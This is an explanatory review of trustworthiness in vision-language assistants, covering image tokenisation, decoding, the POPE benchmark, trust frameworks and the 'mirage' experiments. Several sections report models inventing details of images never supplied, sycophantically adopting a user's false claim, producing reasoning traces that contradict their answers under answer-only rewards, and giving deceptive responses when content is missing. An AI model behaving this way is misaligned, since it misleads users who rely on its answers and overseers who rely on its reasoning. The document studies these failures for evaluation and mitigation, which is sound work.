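# Trustworthy multimodal reasoning in deployed vision-language assistants

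## How a vision-language assistant turns a picture into an answer

A vision-language assistant is a conversational AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People ask these systems about photographs, scanned letters, charts and screenshots, and act on the answers. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on how the assistant produces an answer, because several of the failures researchers have studied start at a particular step in that process.

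Most developers build such an assistant around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They add parts that turn a picture into the same kind of input the model receives for text. Companies often keep the details of commercial systems secret. For example, Google has not disclosed the architecture of its Gemini models, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026). However, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the design of Gemma 4, Google's family of smaller models that anyone can download. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) does the same for a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

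A user photographs a medicine packet and asks whether it has expired. The packet is marked EXP 03 2026 and it is now May 2026, so the right answer is yes. The photograph may be blurred, or the upload may have failed, so that no image arrives. The user may also state a wrong date in the question ("it's good until August, isn't it?"). Even with a sharp photograph, the assistant must read the expiry date, know today's date and compare the two. Today's date isn't on the packet, so it has to come from text that the product supplies. Reaching an answer in several steps from an image and text together is called multimodal reasoning.

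### From pixels to tokens

A language model represents each text token (a word or fragment of a word) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The photograph has to become a sequence of vectors too.

Gemma 4 starts by resizing the picture. Whoever runs the model sets a limit on the number of image tokens (70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120), and each token covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels. For a photograph of height $H$ and width $W$ and a limit of $N$ tokens, the software multiplies both sides by

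$$f = \sqrt{\frac{48^2 N}{H W}}$$

and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. Suppose the packet photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the digits of the expiry date stand 60 pixels tall. At a limit of 280 tokens the picture shrinks to 912 by 672 pixels and the digits to about 13. At 1,120 tokens the picture keeps 1,824 by 1,344 pixels and the digits about 27. The user, looking at a crisp photograph on the phone, has no sign that the model is working from a much coarser one. Qwen3-VL goes about this differently and lets the number of tokens vary with the size of the image.

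The resized picture goes to the vision encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into vectors describing what is there. Gemma 4's encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and passes them through a series of layers, 27 in the larger version. Every layer updates each patch's vector using information from all the other patches, so the vector for a patch that holds half a digit can also reflect the other half and the letters EXP beside it. The software then merges each three-by-three block of patches into one token.

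The projection converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. In Qwen3-VL, a small two-layer network compresses the vectors from each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into a single visual token of the width the language model uses. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three different depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, which preserves some of the finer detail. Otherwise, it has no separate pathway for images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the preceding Qwen generation, the projected patches enter the language model's input like any other token. The image is then part of the input alongside the words, and nothing in this design forces the model to give it weight.

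The Gemma 4 model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights) has no image encoder. It puts raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication, adds information about their positions, and passes the results to the language model, which does the remaining processing.

### From tokens to words

Given the image tokens and the question, the language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, about 262,000 entries in Gemma 4, as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

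$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z(y)}}{\sum_w e^{z(w)}}$$

Here $z(y)$ is the score of token $y$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score depends on the image, the question and every token the model has already produced (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*). The system picks one token, adds it to the text and recomputes the scores, and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

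Gemma 4 treats every digit as a separate token, so it writes the month on the packet as a 0 followed by a second digit. If the photograph is slightly blurred, the candidates for that second digit might be 3, 8 and 6, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens might score much lower. Softmax would then give the three digits probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) use it for the experiments in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* because it involves no randomness. With greedy decoding, the assistant would write 03 for the packet on every attempt and correctly call the medicine expired. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same photograph and question would lead the assistant to write 08 or 06 on about one attempt in three and tell the user that the medicine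 is still in date.

Sampling is a common default. LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, lists a temperature of 1 for Gemma 4, so the scores go into softmax unchanged (a lower temperature would favour the leading token more strongly). It also lists two cut-offs, neither of which would remove the wrong digits here. The first keeps only the 64 most probable tokens, and the second keeps only as many of those, starting with the most probable, as it takes to make up 95% of the probability.

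Greedy decoding makes an answer repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the blur had made the 8 more probable than the 3, greedy decoding would have given the wrong date every time.

### Writing, and looking again, before answering

Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The Gemma 4 model card on Hugging Face lists this step-by-step thinking as a built-in mode. A marker in the opening instructions turns this mode on, and other markers separate the trace from the answer, so a product can show or hide the trace.

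The model generates the trace with the same mechanism, token by token, and everything it writes becomes input for later tokens. For the packet, it might write, "The date is 08 2026. Today is in May 2026. August comes after May, so the medicine is in date." The comparison is correct, but the model got the digit wrong and the later steps relied on it. A reader could spot the mistake in the trace if the trace correctly reports the evidence and steps that produced the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful, but the way the model generates a trace does not guarantee faithfulness.

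Some models can also go back to the picture while they reason. The model writes a function call, which is a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out. Gemma 4's report illustrates the format with a search for train tickets. For an image, the call names a region or an operation such as cropping. The software cuts the region out of the original photograph, the encoder processes the cut-out as a new image, and its tokens are added to the rest before the model continues. *SpecLook* (2026) works with two models of this kind, DeepEyes-7B and Thyme-RL.

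Zooming in can recover a lot of the detail lost when the full image was shrunk. If the software crops a region of 800 by 600 pixels around the expiry date and applies Gemma 4's resizing rule at 280 tokens, the digits are about 67 pixels tall instead of 13. Zooming can't correct a photograph that was taken out of focus.

### What can go wrong with the packet

A hallucination is output that states something the image does not support. An assistant hallucinates the date if it reports August from a sharp photograph that reads "EXP 03 2026". It also hallucinates if the photograph is too blurred to tell a 3 from an 8 and it reports either digit as fact, even if the digit is correct.

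One possible cause of such errors is the language prior, which is what the model would predict from text alone. Bendre and colleagues cite the usual explanation that this prior dominates when the visual evidence is weak. If most of the packets in the training text were in date, the model could easily answer that a packet in a blurred photograph is in date too.

A grounded answer depends on what the supplied image shows. An answer can be correct without being grounded, since an assistant that called every packet expired would be right about this one. To check, one can swap in a photograph of a packet marked 03 2028 and see whether the answer changes. (Computer-vision researchers also use "grounding" more narrowly to mean marking where an object is in a picture, as the Qwen3-VL report does.) If the upload failed, the assistant has no image to ground an answer in and ought to ask for the photograph.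 Declining to answer or asking for a better image is called abstention. Confidently describing an image that nobody supplied is called a mirage.

The user's remark about August creates a risk of sycophancy, which is giving up what the evidence supports to agree with the user. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, treat it as a separate source of hallucination, because the error comes from the user's words and would not arise with a neutral question. Sycophancy can be tested from behaviour alone, without establishing a motive, by sending the same sharp photograph with and without the remark. If the assistant reads March without the remark but confirms August with it, it is sycophantic. If it reads August both times, it has misread the packet for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion.

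### Five places to change the behaviour

Training sets the model's weights before the assistant is used. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the projection, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text in pictures. They then trained the projection, encoder and language model together on about a trillion tokens, before moving on to longer documents and videos. After that, they trained the model on worked examples of long reasoning, had it imitate stronger models, and used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Developers can also train a model to be cautious. Google included data in Gemma 4's training that encourage hedging and refusals, aiming to reduce hallucination.

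Anyone who deploys the model can change its input. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, lets the operator set Gemma 4's image-token limit for each request, and Google's *Vision understanding* guide recommends a higher limit for the best accuracy on visual tasks. The default matters because few users will change it. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, it was 280 when lucianommartins proposed raising it to the maximum in *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*. An operator can also change the question's wording. Zhao and colleagues have a language model rewrite each question in neutral terms, so that "it's good until August, isn't it?" would become something like "what is the expiry date, and has it passed?"

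At the decoding stage, an engineer can use greedy decoding instead of sampling, or alter the token scores before the model picks a token. Contrastive decoding, the best-known method for altering scores, takes the scores from a normal run and subtracts those from a deliberately misleading run. Altering scores requires access to them, which a business may not have if it only sends requests to somebody else's model.

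An output check examines the finished answer. For example, a separate text-reading program could extract the date from the photograph and withhold the answer if it gives a different date. Measures applied to the input, during decoding and to the output are all inference-time strategies, which act while a trained model is running and don't change its weights.

The surrounding product is everything outside the model. An app can block a question when the photograph is missing, add today's date to the text, show the user an enlarged picture of the expiry date beside the answer, or pass questions about medicines to a pharmacist. The Gemma 4 report recommends this system-level approach and leaves the choice of safeguards to the developers who build on the model. These steps don't make the model better at reading dates, but they can change how a misread date affects the user.

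### POPE, the yes-or-no test

Many experiments on these faults use a test called POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to measure object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that are not in the picture. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The older method was to ask the model for a caption and count the wrong objects in it. That requires hand-written rules for picking objects out of free text, and the count changes with the wording of the request and the length of the caption.

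Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection in which people have labelled everyday objects, and used only photographs with more than three labelled objects. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. The test comes in three versions, which differ in how the designers pick the absent objects:

- The random version draws them at random.
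- The popular version takes the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection and missing from this photograph.
- The adversarial version takes absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph. Jayakumar and Thilak give the example of a snowboarding scene and a question about skis.

An assistant that answers from expectation should do worst on the adversarial version. Each version has 3,000 questions, for a total of 9,000. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger edition that adds photographs from two more collections and has 27,000 questions.

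The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects really present that get a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Half of the correct answers are "yes", so an assistant that always said yes would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67%. An F1 in the sixties is therefore not a good score. Li and colleagues also record how often a model answers "yes", which reveals this pattern.

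Even reading off a one-word answer takes some care. An evaluator can search the generated text for "yes" or "no", or compare the scores of the two words at the first position. Jayakumar and Thilak point out that a vocabulary holds several entries for the same word, with and without a capital or a leading space, so the comparison has to include the ones that the model actually produces.

The answer key has faults too. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked all 500 photographs and found wrong labels on 9.3% of the questions marked "yes" and 1.7% of those marked "no". Another 13.8% of the "yes" questions and 4.3% of the "no" questions were ambiguous. The corrected test drops the ambiguous questions, leaving 2,774 in the random version, 2,727 in the popular and 2,684 in the adversarial, according to *SpecLook*. Errors of this size could account for a difference of about one point between two methods on the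 original labels.

Zhao and colleagues turned POPE into a test of sycophancy by adding a false hint to each question, as in "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." The original questions cover only whether an object is present. Li and colleagues left number, attributes and position for later work, and they warn that a model with a higher score is not necessarily more capable. For the photograph of the medicine, POPE could include a question about whether there is a bottle in the picture, but not one about the date on the label.

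## Four views of what would make such an assistant trustworthy

Trust is a person's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a user can trust an assistant that misreads expiry dates or distrust one that reads them perfectly. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses this distinction to define when trust in an AI model is warranted.

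On one view, a person trusts a model when she believes it will keep to a "contract", meaning the behaviour she is counting on, and accepts the risk that it won't. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. An experimenter can test this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. Suppose a user trusts a medicine app because it looks professional. Her trust would stay the same if the app switched to a worse model, so it is unwarranted even if the current model reads dates well.

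Jacovi and Miller insist that the contract be explicit. For the medicine packet, it might require the assistant to report the date on the packet, compare it correctly with today's date, and ask for another photograph if the date is illegible. This contract doesn't cover whether a medicine that spent the summer in a hot car is still good. It also depends on context, because an assistant might fulfil it for dates printed on cardboard but not for dates stamped into foil. A user who knows this can still get good use out of the assistant, and she is warranted in trusting it on cardboard and distrusting it on foil.

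Warranted trust can have intrinsic or extrinsic causes. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands how the model actually reaches its decisions and finds that this matches her idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, which she may know from test results, a record of use or an expert's opinion. The paper describes extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires test cases that resemble the model's later inputs and a score that measures whether the model keeps the contract.

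The person holding the packet is warranted in relying on the assistant when it has the property she is counting on and she has evidence that it does.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a list of such properties in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that it is now revising. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a trustworthy system is:

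- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats the first item, validity and reliability, as the base for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. An assistant could read every date correctly and still fail on another item, for example by leaking photographs of people's prescriptions.

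Researchers who work on vision-language assistants mostly argue about what gives an assistant validity and reliability, and about what would count as evidence of these properties.

### Better training, with accuracy as the proof

One view is that trustworthiness comes from training and can be measured with test scores. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the hallucinated segments of a model's answers, then trained the model on the corrections. With only 1,400 annotated samples, they cut its hallucination rate by 34.8%. They present this as an improvement in trustworthiness and claim the best trustworthiness among open-source models of the time. The title of *RLAIF-V* (2024) includes the phrase "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness", referring to OpenAI's vision model at the time. Its evaluation uses 120 images and 360 instructions, and the trustworthiness score is the share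 of comparisons in which a model's answer beats GPT-4V's.

This approach has several advantages. A change to the weights applies in every product that uses the model, without anyone having to switch it on. It can also address causes that other measures can't. Zhao and colleagues, who favour correcting models at run time, concede that run-time measures cannot fix problems caused by biases in pretraining or deficiencies in the data. The person with the packet mainly wants the right answer, and if the assistant gave it in 999 cases out of 1,000, she might reasonably not care how it did so.

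If this view is right, other failures should become less common as training raises accuracy. A model that scores better on packets should also invent fewer dates, give in less often to a user who says August, and notice more often that no photograph arrived. A model that gained accuracy while one of these failures stayed the same or got worse would be evidence against the view. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) reports one such case: the newest version of a model can be more prone than older versions to describing images that nobody supplied. Developers could train against this failure too, so the finding doesn't refute the claim that training fixes these failures, but it is a bigger problem for the claim that higher accuracy shows the training has worked.

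A stronger version of the training view holds that bigger models will solve the problem by themselves. Goyal (2026), in *The Expense of Seeing*, calls this the "dominant orthodoxy" and argues against it, so the label is an opponent's. He proposes to measure what a model loses by having to look, which he calls the toll of seeing:

$$\text{ToS} = S_{\text{SymT}} - S_{\text{Full}}$$

$S_{\text{Full}}$ is the model's score with the image, and $S_{\text{SymT}}$ is its score when text containing everything relevant to the task replaces the image. For the packet, an evaluator would compare the model's answers from the photograph with its answers from the typed words "EXP 03 2026". If the model is right 95% of the time with the text and 80% with the photograph, the toll is 15 percentage points.

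Goyal expects the problem to grow with model size, because the language model improves faster than the component that feeds it visual information. Overall accuracy would still rise, hiding the widening gap. He does not test this hypothesis. His argument also assumes that the link between image and language model is narrow and has a fixed capacity. This assumption fits some designs less well. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses more tokens for larger images and feeds in visual detail at several layers.

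### Correcting a trained model while it runs

Most businesses that offer an assistant did not train its model and can't retrain it, so the idea of correcting the model in use appeals to them. Zhao and colleagues call such inference-time strategies "a promising path toward trustworthy multimodal reasoning". Their strategy compares the model's token scores under the user's wording with its scores under a neutral rewording.

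They base their case on the view that sycophancy arises when a model relies too heavily on language at the expense of the image. If so, the model often has the visual evidence already, as when it reads "March" in the image until the user mentions August, and the correction only has to keep the user's remark from overriding it. An operator who discovered the fault could in principle add a correction within a week, whereas retraining requires suitable data, computing power and access to the weights.

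The diagnosis doesn't fit a photograph that the software has shrunk until the digits are unreadable. Adjusting the token scores can't recover them, but cropping the original image might, so whether run-time correction can work depends on the method.

If the idea works as its supporters hope, a correction should remove the fault on questions and models other than those used to tune it. It should also leave good answers alone. When a user correctly says "it ran out in March, didn't it?", the assistant should still say March. It would count against the idea if a simpler change, such as rewriting the question or switching from sampling to greedy decoding, worked as well. It would also count against it if the correction replaced one error with another, for example by making the model say "no" more often whatever the picture shows. On a yes-or-no test like POPE, that can look like fewer hallucinations.

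Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the limits set by pretraining and warn that parts of their method may not carry over well to other languages or unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Answers that depend on the image, and reasoning that shows how

Suppose a test contains photographs of 100 packets of medicine, of which 90 are in date. An assistant that ignores the photographs and always answers "in date" scores 90%. Another assistant reads every photograph but gets 12 of them wrong, and scores 88%. The first assistant has the higher accuracy even though it misses all 10 expired packets.

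A third position holds that an answer must depend on the image and that the written reasoning must report how. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept much of their accuracy on visual tests without the images, and that the models' explanations still read as though the images had been provided. They conclude that neither accuracy nor a reasoning trace "can verify that visual evidence was actually used".

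Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, find a related problem in models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. The usual reward depends on whether the final answer is right and in the required format, not on whether the reasoning is sound. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on questions about where things are in a picture. Its average accuracy over seven tests was about 65%, one point above the original model's. Yet in about a quarter of cases, the reasoning trace supported a different answer from the one the model gave. In one example, the trace leads to "lamp" but the model answers "box". More than a quarter of the traces' statements about the image were wrong, according to the AI model they used as a judge. *PaLMR* (2026) blames the same kind of reward for correct answers that rest on visually inconsistent reasoning.

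*Faithful-MR1* (2026) requires the model to perceive the relevant evidence faithfully and then use that evidence in its reasoning. An assistant could fail at either step with the packet. It could misread 03 as 08, or it could write down 03 correctly but then answer from habit that the medicine is in date. The second failure is harder for a user to catch, because the part of the trace she can check against the packet is correct.

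The strongest reason to want all this is that a shortcut works only while the world matches the model's expectations. An assistant that has learned that packets are usually in date will do well until someone asks about old packets from the back of a cupboard. A faithful trace would also make possible what Jacovi and Miller call intrinsic trust, which requires the person to understand the model's true reasoning process. A merely plausible trace can't provide that understanding.

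If this position is right, some models should be accurate while depending little on the image, and models that depend less on the image should fail more when a picture is unusual. If accuracy and dependence always rose together, there would be no need to measure dependence separately. A further objection to demanding faithful reasoning is that a pharmacist can read a date correctly and still explain poorly how she did it. If assistants with unfaithful traces were just as reliable on unfamiliar photographs as assistants with faithful ones, users would have little reason to insist on faithful traces.

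Critics of accuracy scores also disagree about how to measure a model's dependence on the image. Goyal objects to tests that remove the image because they don't show how well a model extracts information from an image it has. That's true, but they do show whether the model needed the image to get its score. An evaluator would do better with Goyal's text replacement to find out why an assistant misreads packets, and with removing or swapping the photograph to check a suspicion that the assistant isn't using it.

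### A system in a stated use

So far this section has discussed trust in a model. NIST treats trustworthiness as a feature of a system in its context of use, and ties it to the organisation that runs the system and the people who oversee it. It asks for accuracy figures from test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and says that released systems are often assessed through ongoing testing or monitoring. It also warns that working on the characteristics one by one won't make a system trustworthy, since trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". NIST groups the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

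Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, favour a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operating context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written such arguments for machines built to a precise specification, which AI models lack. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training, and its behaviour varies with the wording of the prompt. The supplier may also update the model in ways the system owner can't control. Because a sound argument could soon become outdated, they want the safety case linked to continuing evaluation.

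The medicine packet example shows why the use matters. An assistant that misreads 2% of expiry dates will probably make no mistakes in a household checking 20 packets, and if it shows an enlarged picture of each date next to its answer, the user has a good chance of noticing any mistake. A charity that uses the same model to sort 50,000 donated packets without human review should expect about 1,000 misread dates. The direction of the error also matters, because throwing away good medicine is wasteful, but handing out expired medicine could leave a patient untreated. NIST notes more generally that some failures cause more harm than others, and that people may need to intervene where a system can't detect or correct its own errors.

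On this view, a model can be fit for one job but not another, and a benchmark score shouldn't be assumed to hold in a new setting without a fresh check. Small product changes should matter too. For example, lowering the limit on image tokens could make an assistant worse at reading small print without changing its name or published scores. The view would be much weaker if scores from a good benchmark reliably predicted performance wherever people used the model. It would also be weaker if organisations that wrote safety cases and monitored their systems caught no more failures than organisations that didn't.

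A weakness of the NIST framework is that it gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two teams could follow it conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same medicine app.

### Which views can go together

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, and several researchers hold more than one of these views. Zhao and colleagues consider combining run-time correction with training a promising direction. Asadi and colleagues want assistants to compare their answers with and without the image before replying, as a run-time check of whether the answers depend on the image. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems* (Agarwal, 2026) announces a talk on the unreliability of explanation methods, domain-specific safety tests and training medical models to reason.

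The best-developed combination uses training to produce grounded reasoning. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) first trains a model on examples that set out the visual observations, the question's requirements and the relevant knowledge along with the answer, and only then applies reinforcement learning. Kancheti and colleagues build the requirements into the reinforcement learning itself. Their method maximises the ordinary reward $R_{\text{task}}$ subject to minimum standards:

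$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_C] \ge \tau_C, \quad \mathbb{E}[R_S] \ge \tau_S, \quad \mathbb{E}[R_G] \ge \tau_G$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over its outputs. $R_C$ records whether the trace supports the final answer, $R_S$ is the share of its statements about the image that a judging model accepts, and $R_G$ measures how well the regions it marks match the correct ones. Each $\tau$ is the minimum for that measure. Each standard also has a weight, which grows while the model falls short of the standard and shrinks once the model meets it:

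$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + \eta\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k)$$

In this rule, $\bar c_k$ is the average score on standard $k$ in the latest batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The method keeps each weight between zero and a fixed maximum. It counts $R_C$ and $R_S$ only for correct answers, because otherwise the model could meet both standards by giving tidy reasoning for wrong answers.

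The share of traces that contradicted the answer fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, and accuracy was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Simply adding the extra measures to the reward also made contradictions rarer, but it lowered accuracy. So training for accuracy and training for sound reasoning can support each other, though apparently only when combined with some care.

These numbers are weaker evidence for the combination than they seem. The authors also use their training rewards as diagnostic measures, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what the judges accept. The experiment shows that the traces are more consistent and more accurate, but it doesn't show that they are faithful, because a trace can agree with the answer and describe the image correctly without being how the model reached the answer.

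A safety case can use all of this work as evidence, so the whole-system view is compatible with better training and run-time checks. The four views still conflict on two points. Accuracy isn't enough evidence of trustworthiness if a model can be accurate while ignoring the image. And a model can't be certified as trustworthy in general if its trustworthiness depends on how it is used.

### Six questions that divide them

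Experiments can help to settle these disagreements by answering six questions:

1. **Does the answer depend on the image?** If an assistant gives the same verdict on packets marked 2026 and 2028, a high test score is no reason to rely on it.
2. **Does the written reasoning report what the model saw?** If it doesn't, showing a user the trace may only produce unwarranted trust.
3. **Does the assistant keep to the image when the words are false?** The false words may come from the user or from a sticker on the packet. It would help the case for training if more accurate models resisted them better.
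4. **Do run-time corrections remove the fault?** The alternative is that they move it elsewhere, or that a simpler change would have done as well.
5. **Can the assistant recognise when it should not answer?** A score that counts only correct answers gives no credit for requesting a sharper photograph, and the contract for the packet requires exactly that.
6. **Do test results hold when people use the assistant?** The better they hold, the more a benchmark can justify by itself, and the less there is for monitoring and a use-specific argument to add.

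## Does the answer depend on the image?

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on an image is to remove the image. If an assistant gives an expiry date without having received a photograph of the packet, the date can't have come from the packet. Asadi and colleagues, who coined the term "mirage", published a large set of such experiments in March 2026.

### Asking about pictures nobody sent

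Phantom-0 is a collection of 200 open-ended questions that presuppose a picture, ten in each of 20 categories, from X-rays and tissue slides to number plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. The models received each question as text alone, with no other instructions. Questions that could pass for general ones, such as which phase the moon is in, included a request to answer from the image.

GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on about 19,000 samples, which they used to build a detector for mirage responses.

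The invented details are specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. The models also made up expiry dates, so the user whose upload failed could well get a confident date for the packet.

With 200 questions, a measured rate of 60% could be off by about seven points either way by chance. The judge could also count a vague response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor sounded unsure. Neither problem is big enough to explain rates this high.

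Prompt wording made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, which evaluators often do to improve accuracy, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The companies' own chat products noticed a missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed that advantage. A developer's software could easily add such a line automatically, even when the upload has failed.

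In medicine, the invented answers tended towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis from five kinds of picture (chest X-rays, brain scans, heart traces, pathology slides and pictures of moles), 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

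This experiment tested only one model, and the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged the skew, since people who ask for a "final diagnosis" of a mole usually have some reason to worry about it. Models also make errors in the other direction. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray showed clear lungs, which could reassure someone who is ill.

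Training can greatly reduce the problem, at least on one test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the developers removed important content from some training requests, such as the image that a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. They then tested models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images deleted. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

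GPT-5 is nevertheless among the models with high mirage rates on Phantom-0. This may be partly because the two measurements differ. OpenAI counted responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, whereas Asadi and colleagues counted every response without a caveat. The settings also differed, and the training may have worked best on requests that resembled the training examples. An operator can't assume that the 9% figure applies to photographs of medicine packets. All these commercial models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

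### How much of a test score survives without the images

Phantom-0 measures whether a model notices that it has no image. A separate question is how many marks a model can earn on established visual tests without one. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}}$$

MMMU-Pro is a test of 1,730 multiple-choice questions from 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 got 829 right (47.9%) without the images and scored 76.0% with them, a gain of 28 percentage points. Its mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, is therefore about 63%. Across four models and six tests, the average mirage score for a model was between 70% and 80%.

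This ratio gives models credit for lucky guesses. If every question has four options, as the paper describes them, random guessing earns 25%. Subtracting that from both scores gives

$$\frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} \approx 0.45$$

So GPT-5.1 didn't need the images for a little under half of its score above chance. Chance matters even more in a yes-or-no test such as VQA-RAD, one of the six, made up of radiology questions. A model that scores 75% with the images would have a mirage score of 0.67 if it guessed at random without them.

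The prompts for the multiple-choice tests also told the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that followed this instruction couldn't decline. The blind scores therefore show how much of each test can be solved from its text, but not what the model would do if a user forgot to attach a picture.

A model can answer many questions about images without seeing them. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a part of the test it hadn't seen, this "super-guesser" scored higher than every leading model they compared it with. It also beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

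The super-guesser had an advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on 100,000 questions by the same question-setters. It could learn which answers the question-setters tend to make correct and which wrong options they tend to offer. It beat the radiologists without being able to read an X-ray, so a high score on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read one.

Test designers try to remove questions that can be answered without the image. A common method is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and drop the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, scores were higher without the instruction to guess in 23 of the 30 subjects, and lower in five.

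They infer that a model in "mirage mode" uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. The inference rests on one model, and the extra instruction did more than tell the model that the image was missing, because it also asked for a reason for the chosen answer. Whatever the mechanism, designers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess will leave in many that it can answer without the image.

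### What happens when the blind questions are removed

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for repairing an existing test. They run every model they want to compare on the test without its images and delete any question that at least one model gets right. They then run the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

They applied it to MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images), and it removed about three-quarters of each test. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. The blind figures come from the paper's counts of correct answers.

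| Test | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (428 of 1,730 questions left) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (514 of 2,000 left) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
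| MicroVQA (240 of 1,042 left) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

These counts conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model's score without images exceeded its gain from them on every test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain also exceeded its score without images on MedXpertQA-MM. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three tests, so the most accurate model was also the one that depended most on the images.

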